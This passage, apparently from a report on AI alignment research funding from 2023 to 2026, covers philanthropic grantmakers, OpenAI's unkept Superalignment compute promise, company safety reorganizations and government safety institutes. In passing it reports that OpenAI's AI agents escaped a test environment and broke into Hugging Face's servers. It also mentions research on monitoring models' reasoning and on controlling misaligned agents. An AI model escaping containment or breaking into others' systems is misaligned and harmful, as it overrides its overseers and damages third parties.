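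Some of the funding gaps closed. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ran a private fund for research on digital sentience. Lightcone lost a major supporter while it was still dealing with the FTX claim, and in late 2024 it asked the public for $3 million to get through the following year. It survived, and in July 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, announced a grantmaking platform called Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz was among the platform's first funders, with a planned contribution of about $5 million. A donor's change of priorities can evidently reverse within two years, but this helps only the groups that have survived until then.

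### The closure in Oxford and the change at MIRI

The field's two oldest institutions also stopped or changed their work in 2024, but in both cases the evidence points to causes other than funding.

Open Philanthropy awarded the Future of Humanity Institute about £13.3 million in 2018, an exceptional sum for a group in a philosophy faculty. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. In its closing statement, the institute referred to "administrative headwinds". Anders Sandberg, a longtime member who wrote its final report, described the fast-moving, multidisciplinary group as a poor fit for a university with slow, strict procedures. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

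This account comes mainly from the institute's side. Reputation may have played some part near the end, because Bostrom apologized in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. But the freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it. A larger grant could not have solved the problem, because the university would not let the institute accept one. Grants of this kind depend on the host as well as the funder. At Oxford the donors stayed interested longer than the university did. The reverse happened in the 1970s to AI researchers at Edinburgh, whose university supported them for longer than their research council did.

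MIRI changed direction because its leaders lost confidence in their own research. In late 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the main line of work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halted the development of more powerful systems. That June, its remaining researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, decisions and agents are, left to continue independently. MIRI had been the main institution for that research.

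MIRI cancelled this work because of its judgment about the results, not because it was short of money. It had received two gifts of cryptocurrency in the spring of 2021, together worth about $20 million, and did not hold another public fundraiser until December 2025. The researchers who left still believed in the work and had to find their own funding, often from the small grantmakers whose troubles began soon afterwards.

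### Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

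Much of the growth comes from a few large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for studying how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

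These totals count each grant in the year Coefficient Giving commits the money, but the groups will spend it over several years. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year, and Epoch's to about $23 million. The amount researchers can spend in 2026 has therefore grown by less than the totals have, though it has still grown a great deal. Epoch's new grant is more than double what the same funder gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly income from that funder has risen at least two and a half times.

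Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the speed. Its staff think that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, which makes early work more valuable. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organizations ready to use the money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so by late November.

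Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is starting an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions reduce the kind of waiting that pushed people out of medical laboratories when grant renewals came late, but they also leave less time to find weaknesses in a plan. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main limit.

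Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years. The US health research budget grew far more slowly than that before its growth stopped, and young researchers still suffered when it did. The new multi-year grants protect their recipients for now, but several of the largest will come up for renewal at about the same time, in 2028 and 2029.

### The other funders in late 2026

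Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, gives the best overview of the rest. Its figures cover AI safety, which includes policy and field-building as well as alignment research. The origins of the Facebook, Skype and Google fortunes are common knowledge and are not taken from the bulletin.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
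| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook) | $409 million | $1 billion, own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million, estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million, an earlier target |
| Macroscopic | Origin not given; it also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million, planned maximum for all causes |
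| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies | not given | $100 million, target |
| SFF | Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | none | $45 million, own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million, estimate | $40 million, from private communication |
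| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | $10 million | $20 million, estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | almost none | $11 million, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers (technology investing) | not given | $10 million, estimate |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | $6 million | $8 million, extrapolated |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | Donations from the public and other funders | $1.2 million | $4 million, estimate |

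Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than its own $351 million because Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 percent of the 2025 total and would provide about 54 percent in 2026. The 2026 share is much less certain because it depends on plans and on a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience program, but by November it had not published a list of them.

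The table also has fewer independent sources of money than rows. Moskovitz appears in three rows under his own name, and BlueDot passes on money that partly came from Coefficient Giving, so some dollars are counted twice. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz now both depend heavily on AI, whatever their origin. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. Astralis is unusual in refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

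Funders often delay or drop plans of this kind without announcing it. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. It does not seem to have done so, and the promise is no longer on its website. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and promised decisions on two by the summer. By November 1 it had not announced winners for any of them. The head of its AI safety program had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Applicants may still receive funding, but they cannot count on it when planning their research.

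### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed with money left

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported people whose projects were too small for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to notice. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Many went to individuals who were trying out a research idea or working without an employer. In 2023 EA Funds, which ran the fund, tried to make it less dependent on Open Philanthropy's staff and money. Open Philanthropy supported the change by offering the fund two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million.

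Through 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. The public database of its grants is incomplete, but a separate chart of its payments shows the same figures for 2025, so missing records do not explain the fall.

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they were stepping back. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* that donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended, so they thought it right to close the fund instead of handing it over. According to Manifund, they also cited friction with the institution around them over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics.

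LTFF closed mainly because it lacked people with the time and freedom to make grants. It had been short of money in 2023, but it still had about $3.7 million when it closed, more than three times what it had given away in all of 2025. The managers sent about $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor has a full-time head, which may solve the shortage of time. Like Coefficient Giving, its founders at EA Funds are betting that a great deal of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations able to use it. By November 1 the new fund had published no grants.

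The gap also affected small donors. Longview Philanthropy was closing its own public fund, which it says raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity, which helps people choose where to donate, had relied on these two funds for its work on catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. The charity will therefore hold at least part of the money it receives from October 2026 until it finishes new evaluations in early 2027.

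BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has partly replaced LTFF for newcomers. By November 1, 2026, it had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000 and 95 larger grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. This is far more grants than LTFF ever made in a year, but most of them help people get started. LTFF was one of the few funds that would consider an application from a theorist without an institution who had already spent five years on an unfashionable problem and needed a salary for a sixth.

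### Grants lost in a record round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its main 2026 round, the largest in its history. It had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, provided $29.03 million. Tallinn had been the only funder in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

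Even so, some applicants the evaluators had recommended got nothing from the round. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organizes SFF's grants, can decline to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organizations about 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

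SFC at first told evaluators that its advisory organizations panel would vote on proposals and could veto them. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC later called this a miscommunication caused by "internal confusion". The panel only advises SFC, which makes the decision. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. He wrote on September 9 that the process had caused confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some evaluators, and delays in grant decisions, and that SFC had not facilitated some of the recommended grants.

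Clearer rules would have prevented the administrative confusion and perhaps the delays, but SFC would still have turned some projects down. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A company that helps pay for a project is entitled to consider the harm the project might do. Organizations active in the field are well placed to spot that harm, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and influence. SFC tells evaluators how many panel members were for and against a grant but keeps each organization's answer private, so an applicant cannot easily tell whether a rival's opinion influenced the decision.

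In another case, a researcher lost funding for a stated reason other than the quality of his work. On September 30 SFF announced a grant for John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, and three days later it withdrew the recommendation. In a statement quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received an earlier fast grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended sum.

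A donor may refuse to support someone for such a reason, and a university might also discipline an employee over public remarks, but the notice and procedure differ. A professor normally keeps a salary during an investigation, whereas an independent researcher can lose a year's expected income in three days. The early payment gave Wentworth some protection, because it is much harder for a funder to recover money than to withhold it.

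Lightcone Commons could in principle give such people a second chance, because it has its own evaluators and lets each funder choose which projects to support. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each gives in that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, a project that needs $300,000 gets $200,000 from the first and $100,000 from the second. Lightcone Commons tells prospective donors that they commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. If the smaller funder leaves, the larger one has to provide the other $100,000 or the project will be underfunded.

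The platform hopes to run a round every month, so a rejected applicant would not have to wait a year to reapply. It also lets some invited grantmakers spend money immediately on their own judgment, which resembles the Future Fund's regranting. Nathan Young (2026), one of the platform's evaluators, asked colleagues in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* to list the errors of that period, because he suspected that the field was back in "freewheeling regranting much like 2022".

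SFC expects to decline more SFF grants and to consult its panel more often if the coming years bring more "AI-related chaos".

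## Alignment research paid for by AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

Philanthropists pay mainly for researchers outside the AI companies. The companies employ many alignment researchers themselves. They also control full access to the newest models and the computing power needed to run large experiments on them, both of which outsiders mostly lack. Since 2023, governments have also paid for some alignment research, mostly through institutes that test AI models.

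### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. At the time, companies trained their models partly on human judgments of the models' answers. Sutskever and Leike expected this method to fail once people could no longer follow what a model was doing.

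The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Other AI systems would help people judge its answers during training. Automated searches would look for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods caught them.

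The work needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Few funders of alignment research had committed that much for that long.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

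Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's computing shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to get computing for the team, then stopped working at the company. Another source said that the team had been short of computing from the start. The first account would mean that a boardroom quarrel unrelated to the program's results damaged its research, while the second would mean that OpenAI's managers had never budgeted for the computing they promised.

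OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Two months later, after US senators asked in a 2024 letter whether it would honor the commitment, the company replied that it would, and that the 20 percent had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. NDTV reported that Altman repeated this in a public post.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute, so the new team could not claim the whole 20 percent. But they reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. The promise is much easier to keep if all safety work counts toward it.

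Nobody told the team how to calculate its share, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown enormously since. Suppose, as an invented example, that this computing came to 100 units a year and that the company's total then tripled every year:

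| Year | Company's total | Share if the promise means 20 units a year | Share if it means 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7 percent | 0.2 percent |

Over all four years, the promise amounts to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing on the generous reading and half of one percent on the other. OpenAI could therefore meet the literal terms of its promise while giving alignment a shrinking share. Because the four years end in July 2027, it can still say that most of the computing is yet to come.

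In effect the announcement worked like an authorization from Congress, and the managers who met every quarter controlled the appropriations.

### Reorganizations at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research division. Holmes defended the move in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but acknowledged that critics had good reason to doubt it. A sensible argument for the move is that researchers who work beside the people training a model have a better chance of getting their methods used. But they also compete directly with those people for computing power, without a leader whose only job is to argue for alignment.

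OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then:

| Date | Change | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Closed the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI | Its leader left and others moved |
| Early 2026 | Closed the mission alignment team | Seven people moved |
| July 2026 | Put safety and research under one new vice president | The head of safety systems left |
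| July 2026 | Divided the Preparedness team's work by subject (OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team) | Apparently no job losses |

The loss of alignment research was probably smaller than this list suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, so despite its name it was not a group of alignment researchers. The merger described in Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) changed who was in charge but did not by itself end any project.

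The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold Preparedness's responsibilities, so the dispute is partly about wording. Constantin worries that no single team has a full view of the risks any more, which is a fair concern about risk assessment but has little bearing on research budgets.

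Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, a former leader of its safety teams, its chief futurist and its head of ethics all left within a few weeks. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. This upheaval came in July 2026, just after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The timing suggests that alignment budgets do not simply follow need.

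OpenAI still has a large safety staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of its board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). He said that other teams had taken over some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research. But his total includes people who write rules for the models' behavior, build guardrails and investigate incidents, so the number doing alignment research must be smaller. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes for models still in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its own staff use, and further safeguards for the public versions.

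### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported the firings on October 1, and OpenAI publicly defended the decision on October 9.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material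 before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said exactly what the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The effect on research is a little clearer. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of bad intentions. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a paper in which researchers from several companies and institutes urged developers not to lose this ability through careless training. Balesni was still working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve it when OpenAI fired him. An agenda like this relies more on a few persuasive people than on a budget, so it can suffer even if OpenAI spends as much on monitoring as before.

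The researchers also fear that the company's handling of the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly. A dismissed employee loses salary, computing resources and access to unreleased models on the same day, whereas a grantee who loses a funder can usually keep the money already received and continue the work.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they were worried about safety. Leike joined it within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued much the same research. Work on the Superalignment agenda therefore continued after the team ended, just as the Bakers continued their work on statistical speech recognition at IBM after DARPA withdrew.

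Anthropic has well-known groups working on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But it does not publish regular figures for their staff or computing power, and it has no legal obligation to keep them at any particular size. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and a court would be unlikely to interpret it as requiring a minimum number of alignment researchers. Anthropic also gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees could appoint directors who care about alignment, but they do not set research budgets.

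Anthropic's best-known voluntary commitment is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In February 2026 the company removed a central promise to hold back training unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The policy still creates work for alignment researchers, who help write the company's risk reports. But Anthropic has shown that it can rewrite the policy when competition makes a promise inconvenient.

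Anthropic's finances put some pressure on discretionary spending. According to Fortune's account of its securities filing of November 2, 2026, the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss is about 3 percent of revenue, so alignment research is in no immediate danger. Anthropic's commitments to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, matter more. They equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth slowed sharply, the company would have to pay for those contracts first, and it could cut research much faster than it could renegotiate them.

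Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and could easily pay for an alignment team of any plausible size. In August 2024 the leaders of DeepMind's main alignment group wrote that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far that year, so it had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, but they gave no headcount.

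Losing funding is therefore a small risk at DeepMind, but its managers have little protection if Google's leadership changes its mind. Google bought the laboratory in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google can also revise DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which, like Anthropic's policy, describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do about them.

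SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, makes part of this work compulsory by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These companies need people who can assess catastrophic risks, but they can comply without paying anyone to work on theory that might help in ten years.

### Company money for outside researchers

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, contributed a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced its own closure, and the Forum then took over. Manifund reports that the fund named its most recent grantees in December 2025 and seems to be winding down, with the remaining money reserved for narrow, urgent projects.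 The four companies have made no large further contributions that are publicly known, although by 2026 they were spending many times $10 million on computing every week.

Companies have since made other commitments, mostly one at a time:

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents | Computing "valued at $250 million" | Five years |
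| Google DeepMind and four other funders, for multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million in total | Awards of one to two years |
| OpenAI, for the British-led Alignment Project | $7.5 million | One contribution |
| Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers | $5 million | Varies by project |

Nvidia's is by far the largest and longest. But it consists of computing, which cannot pay salaries, and its cash value depends on the assumed price of an hour of chip time.

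The OpenAI Foundation could become far more important than all of these. It has announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million of that by late September 2026. Its goal of $1 billion within a year counts signed agreements, not money paid out. Only one of its three main programs, AI resilience, covers alignment, and that program also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people.

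By November the foundation had publicly named three people on its AI resilience staff, and it had no way for alignment researchers to apply. Researchers therefore cannot plan around this money yet. The foundation's independence is also in question, because its wealth rises with the value of the company whose models its grantees would study. It has so far published too little about its grants for anyone to judge whether this affects its choices.

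### The British institute

Britain's Conservative government promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

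The institute did more alignment research after the name change. In 2025 it put its budget at about £66 million a year, and that July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that grew from £15 million to over £27 million by early 2026. Kyle had left the post by then, so the work had continued through a change of government and a change of minister.

The Alignment Project is only partly government-funded. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI's $7.5 million is roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but says it also wants a stronger independent field. Researchers benefit from the arrangement because a civil servant, not a company, decides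 who gets a grant. But the fund would shrink if its corporate backers did not renew their funding, even if British ministers still supported it.

The institute also has to keep its staff while companies and donors offer them more money. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist before he took charge of Resolution with support from Coefficient Giving.

### The American institute and federal research calls

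The US AI Safety Institute fared worse than its British counterpart. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, about an eighth of the British institute's later budget. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

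President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the next month, and NIST then dismissed dozens of recently hired employees. Recent hires were easier to dismiss because they had fewer job protections, and they made up most of the institute's staff because it was only fifteen months old.

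In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements but focused on demonstrable threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on evaluating foreign AI systems. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

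Britain and the United States each renamed their institute within a year of an election, and neither did so because of research results. In Britain the work changed little, and money for alignment grew. In the United States the new administration also changed the institute's mission. This change resembles the one in the fusion program in 1996, although fusion lost far more money.

The American government has resumed some funding for alignment research under a different label. AI Forge, a program of DARPA and the National Science Foundation that works with CAISI, pays universities for research on interpretability, robustness, assurance and control (ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Its second call set a deadline of November 6, 2026 for short proposals and offered about $1.5 million for one year. The sum is generous, but a doctorate takes about five years,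 so a professor who uses such a grant to take on three students must find new money for them before they finish their courses.

An earlier National Science Foundation program had a similar weakness. In 2023 it offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn, but part of that money came from Open Philanthropy, so even a federal program depended partly on the same fortune as much of the rest of the field.

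### Ending an agenda without announcing it

When the American government terminates a grant, it leaves a public record, so groups such as Grant Witness can keep count. Companies leave much less. Suppose that ten people in a company work on a way to detect deception inside models, and that its managers lose interest:

1. They don't replace the next two people who leave.
2. At the quarterly review they give the group half the computing it asked for, and they refuse its requests for more.
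3. Three researchers join projects that do get computing, because they want to finish something.
4. The managers move the last five to a product team, where they keep their job titles.

Nobody has cancelled anything at any of these steps, and the company can truthfully say it has dismissed no one. Papers may keep appearing for a year because researchers are still writing up old experiments, so outsiders who count publications would notice the change long after the group had gone.

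Other clues are incomplete. Author lists on papers show who has stopped working on a subject, but only if the company lets its researchers publish. Job advertisements show what a company wants next. In one, OpenAI seeks alignment researchers who will build their methods into model training, work with product teams, and publish results that advance the wider science. That is good evidence of demand for practical work, but it doesn't show how much computing power the new employees will get.

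Departing employees are often the best source of information. But Kahn reported that when the Superalignment team closed, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares and was changing the terms. Kahn's sources still spoke anonymously, and the dismissals of 2026 are unlikely to make later sources more willing to talk.

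The most useful disclosure would be the number of full-time researchers and the share of computing for each agenda, reported every quarter using the same definitions. An outside auditor could check the figures without seeing any secret research. Such reports would have made it easy to check whether OpenAI was keeping its 20 percent promise, and its managers would have had to explain the shortfall in late 2023 instead of after the team had closed.

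### The research that companies need anyway

Company funding is arguably more durable than these episodes suggest. Customers won't pay for a model that ignores instructions, invents results or deletes their files. A company that wants to sell AI agents must therefore work on alignment whether or not its leaders worry about superintelligence.

Training models on human judgments began as alignment research, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Companies keep paying for that method and its successors without donors having to persuade them. The Hugging Face break-in probably increased the need for monitoring too, because few businesses will give an agent access to their systems if it might attack someone else's.

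The argument applies much better to some agendas than to others. These ratings are rough estimates, since the companies do not publish how they choose:

| Agenda | Commercial reason to pay for it | Likely durability in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and admit their failures | Customers see the faults every day | High |
| Monitoring and containing AI agents | One escape can cost customers and bring lawsuits | High |
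| Interpretability | It can find hidden faults, but simpler tests are often enough to sell a product | Medium |
| Supervising work that people cannot check | Already useful for long tasks, though most needed for later systems | Medium |
| Agent foundations | No product depends on it | Low |

Superalignment belonged mostly in the fourth row. OpenAI's managers had a commercial reason to want such methods eventually, but they had to choose between using computing power for that research and using it for products they could sell within months. The agenda has probably become safer from cancellation since 2024, because agents now do work that a person would need days to check.

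Even the durable agendas may change under commercial pressure. A company needs its models to behave well in tests and in ordinary use, and training can achieve this without removing a fault that appears only in rare or new situations. Customers cannot ask for protection against a fault they have never seen. If the fault causes a disaster, much of the harm will fall on people who never bought the product, so the company has less reason to prevent it than society does. Babina and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in university research, where patents were of lower quality when companies paid for the work.

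Agent foundations research has no commercial protection. When MIRI stopped doing it, the researchers could not expect an AI company to hire them to continue their work, the way Anthropic hired Leike to continue his. They depend on donors and occasional public grants, and the 2026 federal funding calls did not list their subject.

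## How exposed alignment research is to interruption

Agent foundations is an extreme case, but most alignment research outside the AI companies also depends on a few donors. Manifund's bulletin lists thirteen funders for 2026, but they differ so much in size that a group looking to replace a funder has far fewer than thirteen choices.

### The effective number of funders

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, mostly to study markets, but it works equally well for donors. To calculate it, take each funder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

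*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If *n* funders all give the same amount, each share is 1/*n* and the index is also 1/*n*. The inverse, 1/*H*, is therefore the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Economists call this the effective number. On the bulletin's expected figures for 2026, the calculation looks like this:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Share | Share squared |
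|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54.0 percent | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 13.5 percent | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 10.8 percent | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 5.4 percent | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 5.4 percent | 0.003 |
| Eight others | $202 million | 10.9 percent | 0.002 |
| Total | $1,852 million | 100 percent | 0.330 |

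The inverse of 0.33 is about 3, so the thirteen funders are about as concentrated as three equal ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18. The index for 2025 was 0.54, equivalent to 1.9 equal funders. Concentration has fallen since then, but partly because the 0.33 figure includes money that the newer funders have only forecast.

Several of the figures are soft, and some dollars appear twice. Changing the doubtful entries shows how much they matter:

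| Change to the figures | Effective number |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Add Moskovitz's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient Giving's | 2.9 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published its AI grants | 2.4 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation and hold Longview at its 2025 level | 2.1 |

The double counting makes almost no difference. The forecasts matter more, and a fair estimate is between two and three.

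The bulletin's totals also leave out government programs and what AI companies spend on their own researchers. If three companies each spent $300 million a year on alignment, the effective number would rise to 5.4. The $300 million is an invented figure because none of the companies publishes its spending. But an independent group cannot apply for a company's internal budget, and a researcher inside a company has only one funder.

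A more practical test is whether the other funders could replace the funding if one left. If the OpenAI Foundation stopped giving, the others would have to give 16 percent more to replace its funding. If Coefficient Giving stopped, the others would have to more than double their giving.

### Common exposure to AI company shares

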